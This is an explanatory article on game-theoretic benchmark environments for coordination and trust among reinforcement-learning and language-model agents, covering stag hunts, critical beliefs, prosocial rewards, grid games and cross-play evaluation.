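# Benchmark environments for coordination and trust among learning agents

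## What coordination and trust mean in a game

A benchmark environment for coordination and trust is a game researchers use to measure how well computer programs act together, and whether one will take a risk that benefits it only if another does its part. Some games are tables with two choices per player. Others are simulated road junctions, kitchens, orchards or card games. The players are learning agents, programs that change their behaviour in response to reward or experience. Most use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Some recent ones are language models, which read the rules and answer in text.

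The problem arises wherever separately built programs share a space. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of self-driving cars from several firms, which meet every day in unfamiliar traffic situations. Each firm can train its own cars thoroughly and still not know how they will perform alongside a competitor's.

### Agents, rewards and Markov games

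A reward is a number that an agent receives after it acts. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes, and the agent learns by changing its policy to increase its total reward. For example, an agent that can either hunt or forage might keep a running estimate of the reward from each. Both estimates are 1, and after every round the agent moves the estimate for the action it took a tenth of the way toward the reward it received. If it hunts and its partner stays away, it receives −3 and the estimate for hunting falls to 0.6 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × −3), so next time it forages. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the fuller version of this rule, Q-learning, which also counts the value the agent expects from the situation it ends up in. The review also points out that the partner is learning too, so the reward from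 hunting keeps changing, which is a difficulty that a lone learner does not have.

A Markov game is played over many time steps and has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and all the agents' actions, and a reward for each agent. Two cars approaching a crossing are a simple example. The state is the position of both cars, the actions are "go" and "wait", a car that crosses earns a reward, and both receive a large penalty if they collide. Once the positions are known, the history does not matter. In many such games each agent sees only part of the state, as when a parked van blocks a driver's view. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) treats the matrix game, the payoff table used in game theory, as the special case with a single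 state that both players see in full.

Games differ in how far the players' rewards align. In a common-reward game, every agent receives the group's reward. In a competitive game, one agent's gain is another's loss. In a mixed-motive game, each agent has its own reward, and their interests partly align. Du and colleagues illustrate the difference with football. Players who care only about winning can trust a teammate to pass whenever a pass makes a goal more likely. If each player gets a bonus for scoring, they can no longer trust this, because the teammate may prefer to shoot.

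A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. If everyone drives on the left, nobody gains by switching to the right, so driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is driving on the right. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) note in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that when independent reinforcement learners settle on fixed strategies, those strategies form an equilibrium. It may not be a good one, and much of the research on these games concerns which equilibrium the learners reach.

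### Four problems in one payoff table

In the standard table, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each entry is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| Defect | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

Leibo and colleagues count such a game as a social dilemma when it meets four conditions. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), and taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S). There must also be a reason to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). *Greed* here means only that defecting against a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating with one, and *fear* that mutual defection yields a higher payoff than being the lone cooperator.

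The table below uses their payoffs for the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, and adds the game of choosing which side of the road to drive on, with "left" in place of "cooperate". The last column is computed from the payoffs, where p is the probability that the partner cooperates.

| Problem | R | S | T | P | Reason to defect | Cooperating is a best choice when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
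| Side of the road | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | none; the labels are arbitrary | p is at least 1/2 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | fear | p is at least 1/2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | greed and fear | never |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | greed | p is at most 1/2 |

Choosing a side of the road is a problem of convention, in which drivers must settle on one of several workable ways to coordinate. R equals P, so it is not a social dilemma, and neither driver can gain from the other's mistake. The only difficulty is that the payoffs do not favour either side.

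The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who must all keep to their posts to catch a deer, while any of them could run off after a hare. Hunting together and foraging apart are both equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection is an equilibrium because, with the payoffs above, defecting brings exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does. In chicken, which some authors call the snowdrift game, two drivers reach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Each would like the other to yield, but both do worst if neither yields. In the stable outcomes, one player yields and the other does not, so the players must coordinate on *different* actions, and they disagree about who should yield.

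In *Evolution and the Social Contract*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2009) uses a rowboat to distinguish some of these cases. Two men who sit side by side with one oar each are in a stag hunt, because one man rowing alone turns the boat in circles. If each man has his own pair of oars and a hot dinner waiting on the far shore, each prefers to row whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma. Without the dinner, they may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each prefers not to row whatever the other does, though both would rather be across.

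It is easy to turn one of these problems into another by accident. Raising T in the stag hunt above from 3 to 5 makes it a prisoner's dilemma. Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) starts from a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2 and has the same two players meet again with probability 0.6 after every round. He allows them two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the partner defects and then retaliate by defecting from then on. Over the whole series, two retaliators earn an average of 7.5 each and two defectors 5 each, while a retaliator who meets a defector earns 4 and the defector earns 7. These four totals form a stag hunt. Anyone who builds an environment with prisoner's-dilemma rewards therefore has to consider how long the same partners stay together and whether they can remember what happened.

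### The critical belief

Whether it is sensible to hunt depends on how likely the partner is to hunt. The critical belief, p*, is the lowest probability of the partner hunting at which hunting pays at least as well as foraging. Peysakhovich and Lerer write h for joint hunting, g for hunting alone, c for foraging while the other hunts and m for joint foraging, and they require h > c ≥ m > g. In the letters of the payoff table these are R, S, T and P. (Letters vary between papers. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024), m is the payoff of the lone hunter, who gets mauled.)

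If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting brings p × h + (1 − p) × g on average, and foraging brings p × c + (1 − p) × m. Hunting is at least as good when

p × (h − c) ≥ (1 − p) × (m − g),

and solving for p gives

p* = (m − g) / ((h − c) + (m − g)).

Here m − g is what a hunter loses by hunting when the partner forages, and h − c is what it gains by hunting when the partner also hunts. The critical belief is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. Adding the same number to all four payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the critical belief, so it is convenient for comparing stag hunts whose rewards are on different scales.

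In their experiments with the two-player table, Peysakhovich and Lerer fix h = 2 and c = m = 1 and vary the penalty for hunting alone. The table shows the computed value of p* for each penalty. It also shows the computed share of starting points from which two players end up hunting or foraging, if each player's initial belief is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

| g | p* | Both start above p* and end up hunting | Both start below p* and end up foraging | One above, one below |
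|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| −1 | 2/3 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| −3 | 4/5 | 1/25 | 16/25 | 8/25 |

The reasoning behind the last three columns is theirs. If both players start above p*, they both hunt, see each other hunt, and grow more confident. If both start below it, they both forage and grow more doubtful. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule. The set of starting points that lead to an equilibrium is its basin of attraction. A reinforcement learner has no explicit belief, but its estimates of the payoffs from hunting and foraging play a similar role, as with the agent that hunted alone and lost 3. The lone hunter's payoff therefore affects which equilibrium the players reach, even though neither player receives it once they have settled on one.

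Two terms from game theory describe the conflict. Joint hunting is *payoff-dominant* because it is the equilibrium that gives every player the highest payoff. An equilibrium is *risk-dominant* if its action is the better choice when the partner is equally likely to take either action. Foraging is therefore risk-dominant when p* is above 1/2, and hunting is when p* is below 1/2. A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer reverses this, calling hunting risk-dominant when p* exceeds 1/2, although it correctly links risk dominance to the larger basin of attraction.

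The textbook versions differ a good deal by this measure. Skyrms uses payoffs of 4 for a shared deer, 3 for a hare and 0 for hunting deer alone, so p* is 3/4. In his repeated prisoner's dilemma, p* is 2/3. In the stag hunt in Leibo and colleagues, it is 1/2, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant (all three values computed). Experiments with these three sets of payoffs would be tests of quite different severity, even if all were described as stag hunts.

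### Two senses of trust

Skyrms writes that rational players can reach the better equilibrium of the stag hunt but "need a measure of trust to do so". Trust here means believing that the partner will hunt stag. A player who believes this does best by hunting stag too, so it has no motive to let the partner down. Players miss the better equilibrium when they doubt that the partner will hunt stag, or suspect that the partner doubts them.

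In the investment game, one player sends money that grows on the way, and the other decides how much to give back. The receiver gains by keeping the money, and the sender knows this. Trust here means making oneself vulnerable to a partner who gains by betrayal. The sender still relies on a belief about the partner, but must believe that the partner will act against its own immediate interest.

Philosophers make a similar distinction between trust and reliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who trusts must accept some risk that the other will fail to do what is needed, and both games contain that risk. It also reports Annette Baier's view that trust differs from reliance because it can be betrayed, not just disappointed. On that view, much of what the stag hunt measures is closer to reliance.

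The other three problems in the table involve trust to different degrees. A driver choosing a side of the road has to predict what the other driver will do but has no safer option to give up, so calling this trust adds little to calling it prediction. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players face the risk that only the sender faces in the investment game, and in a single round defection has the higher payoff however confident a player is in the partner. In chicken, yielding is the cautious action because its worst payoff is 1, compared with 0 for driving on. A player who is confident that the other will yield therefore has a reason to drive on instead of yielding.

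A high rate of cooperation is therefore poor evidence of trust. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) object that game models have often treated the two as the same thing, when trust is only one cause of cooperation. They propose to measure trust as reduced monitoring. In their model, a player loses a small part of its payoff each time it checks what its partner did. A trusting player checks every round until it has seen enough cooperation, then checks only occasionally, and returns to constant checking if it catches a defection. Players copy strategies that earn more, and the researchers calculate how often each strategy prevails under this evolutionary process. Trusting strategies raised cooperation most where the temptation to defect was large and least in stag hunts. They still spread in stag hunts, and helped cooperation there too once players sometimes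 defected by mistake. Reinforcement learners may or may not behave the same way, but the measure can be applied to them because it requires only a record of who checked whom.

### Familiar partners and strangers

Self-play means testing agents with the partners they trained with, and cross-play means testing them with partners from separate training runs. The results can differ widely, as they do in Hu and colleagues' lever game, where two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They earn 1 point if they both pull the same one of nine levers, or 0.9 if they both pull the tenth. Agents that train together soon agree on one of the nine and score 1.0. Agents from different runs can't tell which of the nine their partner learned, and if they pick among them at random, they score about 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only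 one that stands out, but ordinary self-play never finds this strategy. Agents trained with other-play, a method Hu and colleagues developed, do find it and score 0.9 in both self-play and cross-play.

To measure cross-play, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, take two separately trained pairs, match the first player of each with the second player of the other, and average the two results. A training method's self-play score is the average over pairs that trained together, and its cross-play score is the average over all mixed pairs. A large gap between the scores means that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their own training.

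### From environment to benchmark

An environment consists of a game's states, actions, transition rules and rewards. It becomes a benchmark when researchers add a test procedure that stays the same across studies, with specified test partners, a score, and baselines for comparison. In the lever game, a cross-play score of 0.11 means little without knowing that blind guessing among all ten levers scores about 0.1.

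The protocol of Wolski and colleagues has most of these parts. They wrote 22 variants of one training method for Yokai, a cooperative game with hidden information, and trained each variant eight times from different random starting points. They discarded the half with self-play scores below 5 and scored the rest by cross-play. The threshold matters because agents that cannot play at all also do badly with strangers, and their low scores would have nothing to do with coordination. Among the 11 remaining variants, agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from another. Partners that differed only in their random starting point were therefore an adequate test, at least for this game and method.

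Someone choosing a benchmark must first decide which problem it should pose. A team that wants to know whether its agents will risk hunting when a partner might not turn up needs a stag hunt with a known p*, since a road-convention game doesn't test this. The next decision is the number of agents, which can change the best action. Suppose a hunt succeeds only if everyone joins, each of the others independently joins with probability 0.9, and p* is 2/3. With one partner, hunting is clearly better. With four partners, the chance that all of them join is 0.9 to the fourth power, or 0.656 (computed), which is just below p*, so foraging is better.

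The choice of partners determines what a score measures. Partners may come from the same training run, from other runs of the same method, or from a different method, or they may be people. An agent's result with one kind of partner is weak evidence of how well it will do with the others.

Leibo and colleagues object that payoff tables are unrealistic, because real cooperation takes time, comes in degrees and happens while each side can partly see what the other is starting to do. They built two grid games that both reduce to a prisoner's dilemma when summarised in a table. The same kind of change to the surroundings encouraged cooperation in one game and discouraged it in the other, a difference that a table would have hidden. However, a table shows its payoffs directly, whereas in a grid game the researcher has to estimate them from play, and training takes far more computation. The lever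 game runs in an online notebook, while Wolski and colleagues needed 176 training runs in Yokai, each taking up to nine hours on one graphics processor.

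## Stag hunts: choosing the payoffs, the players and the grid

A stag hunt can be as small as a table of four payoffs or as large as a grid with twenty hares on it. A designer first chooses the penalty for a failed hunt, then the number of hunters, and then whether they must find the stag before hunting it. Each addition brings the game closer to a real task but adds another reason why agents may end up foraging, which makes it harder to tell whether foragers lack trust.

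### Two players and one table

Peysakhovich and Lerer use a two-player table in which the payoff is 2 for joint hunting and 1 for foraging. Only g, the payoff for hunting alone, differs between versions, so the table isolates the fear of hunting alone.

The agents learn by policy gradient. Each agent picks actions according to a set of probabilities and raises the probability of actions that bring more reward. The agents are independent learners, which means that each treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment.

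Early in training, both agents act more or less at random. If the partner hunts half the time, hunting returns an average of 1 when g is 0, 0.5 when g is −1 and −0.5 when g is −3 (computed), while foraging always returns 1. The early rounds therefore favour foraging when g is −1 or −3. Both agents then hunt less, which makes hunting even less rewarding. If the partner's hunting rate falls from 50% to 40%, the average return from hunting at g = −1 drops from 0.5 to 0.2 (computed). The pair drifts into joint foraging even though each agent responds only to its own rewards.

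The agents in this experiment cannot base a choice on what happened in earlier rounds, except through learning. Peysakhovich and Lerer argue that this restriction does little harm in a stag hunt because, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome is an equilibrium even without memory.

Recent experiments with payoff tables show why the four payoffs need checking. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), the payoffs are 5 for joint hunting, 0 for hunting alone, 3 for foraging while the partner hunts, and 2 for joint foraging. The researchers describe these payoffs as high-risk, but p* is 1/2 (computed), so hunting and foraging have the same expected payoff against a partner who chooses between them with equal probability. Three algorithms reached joint hunting in all 30 runs, and the others did so inconsistently. One of the three successful algorithms failed in battle of the sexes,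 a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. The researchers suspect that this particular stag hunt happened to suit that algorithm.

*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) also uses a stag hunt with p* = 1/2. Some of its agents represent AI systems, while others represent people and value outcomes according to prospect theory, a model of human choice in which losses weigh more heavily than equal gains. Most pairings settled on stag, but pairs of AI agents settled on hare in every setting. The outcome therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the critical belief.

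*The Price of Paranoia* (2026) uses harsher payoffs, with 5 for joint hunting, 2 for foraging and −5 for hunting alone, which gives a p* of 0.70. The researchers predict that their learning rule, which is meant to keep agents cooperating once they have started, lowers this to 0.58. But the published figures are inconsistent. For these payoffs, the paper's formula for the new threshold gives 0.68, and a fall from 0.70 to 0.58 would widen the range of beliefs that favour hunting by 40%, not the reported 17% (0.68 and 40% are computed here). The prediction needs to be recalculated before anyone builds on it.

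### Making one agent care about its partner

A designer who controls the agents can leave the game alone and change what the agents value. Peysakhovich and Lerer call an agent prosocial if it maximises

(1 − α) × its own reward + α × its partner's reward.

An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 0.5 gives both rewards equal weight, and one with α = 1 ignores its own reward. With h for joint hunting, g for hunting alone, c for foraging while the partner hunts and m for joint foraging, the critical belief becomes

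p* = ((m − g) − α × (c − g)) / ((h − c) + (m − g)).

The denominator is the same as for a selfish agent, and the numerator shrinks as α grows. A prosocial agent that forages while its partner hunts counts part of the partner's loss as its own. If it hunts alone, it counts part of what the partner gains by foraging. Both effects make hunting more attractive.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the set of starting points that lead to joint hunting grows as either player becomes more prosocial. They also prove that a single prosocial agent is enough to make joint hunting the only stable result once its α reaches (m − g)/(c − g), the level at which hunting is at least as good for it as foraging whatever the partner does. The selfish partner then keeps meeting a hunter, learns that hunting gives a higher payoff, and hunts too.

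The strength of the second part depends on the payoffs. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's table, c equals m, so α must be 1, meaning the agent would have to ignore its own reward completely. In the stag hunt from Leibo and colleagues, with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 1, a forager earns more when its partner hunts alone than when both forage, so an α of 1/3 is enough (computed).

With α = 0.5, the critical belief in Peysakhovich and Lerer's table is exactly half that of a selfish agent. The next table extends the earlier shares of starting points to prosocial agents, again with evenly spread initial beliefs. All the shares come from the formula, and the undecided starting points make up the rest.

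| g | p*, selfish | p*, prosocial | Two selfish agents | One of each | Two prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 25% hunt, 25% forage | 38% hunt, 13% forage | 56% hunt, 6% forage |
| −1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 11% hunt, 44% forage | 22% hunt, 22% forage | 44% hunt, 11% forage |
| −3 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 4% hunt, 64% forage | 12% hunt, 32% forage | 36% hunt, 16% forage |

In the experiments, one prosocial agent was almost as effective as two, although neither arrangement guaranteed joint hunting. The table suggests a larger difference. But real learners do not start with evenly spread beliefs, and the undecided starting points can lead to either outcome, so the shares indicate the direction of the effect but do not predict its size.

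A prosocial agent can also get more of its own original reward, since it earns 2 from joint hunting and only 1 from foraging. This requires the game to be a stag hunt and the partner to adapt. In a prisoner's dilemma, the partner may exploit the prosocial agent, and in a stag hunt where the partner never learns to hunt, a selfish agent does better. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that adding the partner's reward makes the learning signal noisier, and that an agent with α above 0.5 may learn behaviour that is bad for the pair, so their experiments use only α = 0 and α = 0.5.

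### More than two hunters

Peysakhovich and Lerer next place five agents on a network. In each round, an agent chooses to hunt or forage and plays that one action against all its neighbours. In the star network, one agent is at the centre and the other four are connected only to it. In the fully connected network, each agent plays against the other four.

Making only the central agent of the star prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group hunted, but a single prosocial agent had little influence in the fully connected network. The difference comes from how many neighbours each agent has. If an agent receives the average payoff from its games, hunting is a best response when the share of its neighbours who hunt is at least p*. An outer agent in the star has one neighbour, so once the centre hunts, that share is 100%. In the fully connected network, a lone hunter is one of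 each agent's four neighbours. The other agents need two hunting neighbours when g is 0, three when g is −1 and all four when g is −3 (computed).

The weak-link game is harsher. Each of five players chooses an effort level e from 0 to 5 and receives

A × (the lowest effort in the group) − its own effort.

If A is above 1, everyone does best when all five players choose effort level 5. Any effort level that all five share is also an equilibrium, because nobody gains by working harder than the least active player. The players failed to coordinate well on the best equilibrium even when all five were prosocial and A was high.

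The likely reason is in the payoff formula. Raising effort by one level lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and adds A only if all four others are already at the new level or above. If the others choose at random, as they roughly do early in training, this condition is unlikely to be met at the higher levels. For each step, the table gives the computed chance that it is met and the value of A above which the step raises the expected payoff.

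| Step | Chance that all four others reach the new level | A needed, selfish | A needed, prosocial (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 48% | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1 to 2 | 20% | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| 2 to 3 | 6% | 16 | 9.6 |
| 3 to 4 | 1.2% | 81 | 49 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.08% | 1,296 | 778 |

Being prosocial helps little here because the project already benefits everyone equally, so it only reduces the weight an agent gives its own effort. Peysakhovich and Lerer mix an agent's own reward with the group's average, so an agent with α = 0.5 counts a unit of effort as 0.6 instead of 1 (computed). This has the same effect as making A two-thirds larger, which is far too little to make the last steps attractive.

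A hunt that needs everybody has the same weakness even when agents have only two choices. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), ten language-model agents each choose stag or hare. Hare always pays 12. Stag pays 20 if all ten choose it and nothing otherwise, so an agent should choose stag only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the other nine will too. If those nine decide independently, each must choose stag with a probability of about 94.5% (computed) to reach that chance. After each round, the agents learn whether the hunt succeeded and how many chose hare, but not who did. The instructions also state that everyone earns far more when the group coordinates on stag, so the wording as well as the payoffs may affect their choices.

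### Adding space and time

In a payoff table, hunting is one of two actions, and every agent tries it within a few rounds. On a grid, an agent must move to the right square at the right time, and it may never discover that joint hunting is possible. Peysakhovich and Lerer built three games in which two agents move up, down, left or right on a 5 × 5 grid, and a fourth based on Atari Pong. In all four, each agent learns from images or image-like maps of the board.

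In Markov Stag Hunt, the grid holds one stag and two plants. An agent that steps on a plant receives 1 point, and the plant reappears elsewhere. If both agents step on the stag at the same time, each receives 5 points, but an agent that meets it alone loses g points. The stag moves toward the nearest agent at every step, though it cannot catch an agent that keeps moving away.

A rough calculation shows why joint hunting is hard to discover here. Suppose the stag stands still and the two agents are on random squares. Exactly one agent will be on the stag's square 48 times as often as both will (computed). An agent that lands on the stag finds its partner there one time in 25, so its average reward is positive only if the penalty g is below about 0.21 (computed). An agent that explores at random therefore learns to avoid the stag at almost any penalty, long before it can learn whether its partner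 would help.

The stag's movement changes these odds. A stag that chases the nearest agent often reaches that agent, and the two agents then hunt it together only if the other happens to wander onto the same square. Making one agent prosocial helped little in this game, because an agent that keeps losing points alone learns to avoid the stag even if it values its partner's payoff. Two prosocial agents did better, since each also had an incentive to save the other from being gored. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried a stag that runs away. Their agents never learned to hunt it, because random movement almost never put both agents on its square at the same time.

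In both versions, agents may forage because they have rarely experienced a successful hunt. Researchers who want to measure willingness to take risks should first check that joint hunts happen reasonably often early in training.

In **Harvest**, up to four plants grow on the grid at a time. Each starts young and has a fixed chance of maturing at each step. A young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it. A mature plant gives 2 points to *both* agents, whoever picks it. After maturing, a plant has a fixed chance of dying at each step, and its average life is 20 steps. An agent that waits gets nothing if its partner picks the plant young. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that either agent eventually picks the plant after it matures is at least 1/2 (calculated here, ignoring the delay).

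In Harvest, one prosocial agent did help. Agents that wander at random often pick mature plants by accident, so early in training they experience the reward for waiting. Once one agent waits, the other easily learns to do the same. If plants spend less of their lives young, random behaviour brings more reward, but Peysakhovich and Lerer note that the payoffs of the two equilibria stay the same. A researcher can therefore vary how easily agents discover cooperation without changing the reward for cooperating.

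**Escalation.** One square lights up. If the agents step on it together, each gets 1 point and a neighbouring square lights up. This repeats until one agent leaves the path. The game then ends, and *the other* agent loses points equal to a multiplier times the length of the streak. Each further step still earns 1 point, but the possible loss grows. With a multiplier of 1, and counting only the next step, an agent should continue after a streak of one if its partner is at least 50% likely to continue. This threshold rises to 80% after a streak of four and 90% after nine (computed).

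Escalation can measure how far agents trust each other, because each streak length corresponds to a level of confidence. Average scores in the game changed smoothly with the penalty and with the agents' concern for each other. In Markov Stag Hunt and Harvest, pairs generally end up cooperating all the time or not at all. An average score halfway between these outcomes usually means that some pairs cooperated and others did not, so the share of cooperating pairs is more informative than the average.

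**Escalation Pong.** Each time a player hits the ball, both receive 1 point. If a player misses, the game ends and the other player loses points in proportion to the number of hits so far. The game may also end at random. The agents learn from the screen image, which includes a patch that brightens as the rally gets longer. Training took 380,000 games and three to four hours on a 40-core machine. A clumsy miss hurts the partner as much as a deliberate one, so a researcher should check that both players can keep a rally going before interpreting short rallies as distrust.

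Across the four games, larger penalties generally reduced coordination and prosocial agents generally increased it. These effects were weakest in Markov Stag Hunt and the riskiest version of Harvest. The grid games need far more training than the table version. Markov Stag Hunt and Harvest each took 200,000 episodes averaging 250 steps, or about 50 million steps (computed).

*The Evolution of Trust*, an undergraduate thesis (Nesterov-Rappoport, 2022), provides an open-source version of the table and the three grid games. The grid games run on Gym and PettingZoo, two widely used programming interfaces for reinforcement learning, while the table runs only on Gym. Users can change all the rewards and penalties, but the program won't start if the payoffs break the stag hunt inequalities. It checks only the numbers entered, so it cannot detect a stag that agents will never catch together. The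 thesis describes the reward for a joint catch and the penalty for a lone one as the same number, 5. In the original game, the reward is 5 and the penalty varies, so anyone repeating the original experiment should set the two separately.

### When hunting alone costs nothing

Removing the penalty for hunting alone does not guarantee that agents learn to hunt together. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) used an 8 × 8 version of Markov Stag Hunt with two plants worth 1 point each and a stag worth 5 points to each agent if they step on it together. An agent that steps on the stag alone neither gains nor loses points. Each game lasts 100 rounds. In every training run, pairs of independent learners failed to find joint hunting.

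If trying for the stag took no longer than picking a plant, p* in this game would be only 1/5 (computed), well below that of any table discussed so far. The agents' failure is therefore weak evidence that they avoid risk. A more likely explanation is that a learner sees very few successes. When two agents are placed at random on the larger grid, exactly one being on a stationary stag is 126 times as likely as both being on it (computed). The researchers' remedy fits this explanation. To get partners that hunted, they trained 40 sets of agents with rewards changed to give nothing for plants and 0.1 for stepping on the stag alone. These changes removed the distraction of the plants and drew each agent to the stag, where the other would eventually arrive too.

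The experiment was meant to prepare a new agent to join a partner that already hunts. The new agent cannot practise with this partner, but it has a small set of recorded situations from games between hunters, each with the action a hunter took. Lerer and Peysakhovich train it alongside a simulated partner. Both agents learn from reward, and training also pushes them toward the recorded actions whenever their policies make those actions unlikely. This makes the two more likely to meet at the stag, and the reward they get there can then reinforce joint hunting.

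With a moderate number of recorded actions, training often led to joint hunting. The new agent then scored almost as much with its hunting partner as two hunters that had trained together. Imitating the recordings without learning from reward was not enough, because they covered too few situations.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also prove a result for a simpler learning process, in which two players take turns switching to their best response. It applies to games where an agent gains more from following a convention the more closely its partner follows it. In such games, starting from policies that match the recorded actions never shrinks the set of starting points that lead to the recorded convention, and some recordings enlarge it. In the paper's traffic game, self-play easily settles on one side of the road or the other, and the recorded actions only indicate which side to use. In the stag hunt,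 however, the recorded actions led agents to an equilibrium that self-play had missed.

*Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning* (Lee, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar problem in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. A berry gives 1 point to the agent that collects it, and a stag gives 5 points to each of the two agents that catch it. To catch a stag, one agent must stand next to it while the other steps onto it. The paper lists no penalty for a failed attempt. Three kinds of agent learned only to gather berries. One of these was trained with MADDPG, in which a central network evaluates the actions of all agents during training.

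Lee and colleagues then gave the agents a small extra reward for attending to the same parts of the grid, and these agents learned to hunt. The bonus made them more likely to approach the same object at the same time, but it did not reward them for each other's score or reduce the penalty for failure, so the obstacle had probably been exploration. The researchers also tested the trained agents on grids with only stags, where the hunters did much better than the other agents, and on grids with no stags, where they did somewhat worse. This test takes little effort, and any designer can use it to confirm that a high score comes from hunting rather than efficient gathering.

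### Larger groups on the grid

When a grid has more than two agents, hunters may compete for the stag as well as cooperate to catch it. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends Markov Stag Hunt to four agents. A hare is worth 1 point and needs one hunter. A stag is worth 10 points, needs at least two hunters, and is split equally among them, so two hunters get 5 each and four get 2.5. Hunters leave the game after a successful hunt, so each can catch only one animal.

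In the version with four hares and one stag, agents trained with A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method, mostly learned to hunt hares. In the version with two stags, they reliably learned to hunt stags. The payoffs were the same, but the four agents could now form two pairs, and no agent risked arriving after others had taken the only stag. The comparison is imperfect because the two-stag version also ended five steps after the first successful hunt. Even so, it shows that the number of stags can matter as much as their value.

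The same experiments show that prosocial training can lower an agent's score when its partners do not adapt. Each type of agent played with three unfamiliar partners and was scored on a scale where 1 is roughly the result of an agent trained at length with those partners. In the one-stag game with three partners that always hunted hares, selfish A3C agents scored 1.00, while A3C agents trained on the group's average reward scored 0.09. With three partners that always hunted stags, the selfish agents scored 0.31 and the prosocial agents 0.55. Huang and colleagues' method, which infers the partners' goals from their movements and plans accordingly, scored 0.51 with the hare hunters and 0.74 with the stag hunters.

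Another useful setting is the number of hunters needed to catch a stag. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, varied this number on a 20 × 20 grid with three stags and twenty hares. They raised the stag's value along with the number of hunters required, so that each required hunter's share stayed at 5 points. Most of their agents planned ahead by estimating which animal each of the others was heading for. They then added agents that went for a stag and did not reconsider.

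When a stag needed only two hunters, these committed agents lowered the group's payoff, because the planners coordinated well without them. When it needed three or four, a few helped but too many did harm. At five or six, each additional one helped, and at seven or more, they made no difference until there were enough of them. Since these agents plan instead of learning by reinforcement, the exact numbers may not apply to learners. But the pattern shows that a remedy tested with a two-hunter stag may have the opposite effect with a five-hunter one.

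Two other recent versions concern unreliable or unfamiliar partners. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), two agents on a 9 × 9 grid collect resources and then meet to settle their payoffs. Each gets 4 if both choose stag, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hare hunter always gets 2. Agents trained to be strongly risk-averse settled on hare, with a team return of about 20, while less risk-averse agents settled on stag and earned about 60. With a less reliable partner, the hare hunters kept most of their score, while the stag hunters lost much of theirs.

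*Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests agents in a stag hunt alongside teammates that the researchers do not control. At least two agents must stand next to the stag and try to catch it at the same moment. A failed attempt penalizes the whole team, so no agent can avoid the loss by leaving it to another. This makes the game suitable for testing teamwork with strangers, but less suitable for studying the fear of being let down.

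Language models can also play on a grid. In *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025), they stand in for human partners in a 5 × 5 hunt with one stag and several hares. The researchers considered using pictures, coordinates and relative distances to describe the board to the model. The choice of description adds a source of error, since a model that misjudges the stag's position may look like one that decided not to hunt it.

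The table below compares the variants. Where a game has a numerical penalty for hunting alone, its size is the first setting to report.

| Variant | Agents | Grid | Rewards | Source of risk | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff table, Peysakhovich and Lerer | 2 | none | joint hunt 2, forage 1, alone g | loss when hunting alone | measuring the effect of a known p* |
| Star or full network | 5 | none | as above, with each neighbour | neighbours who forage | finding which agent has most influence |
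| Weak-link game | 5 | none | A × lowest effort − own effort | the least active member | tasks that need everyone |
| Unanimous hunt | 10 language models | none | stag 20, hare 12, failed hunt 0 | any single hare hunter | effects of information in a group |
| Markov Stag Hunt | 2 | 5 × 5 | stag 5 each, plant 1, alone −g | meeting the stag alone | fear and exploration combined |
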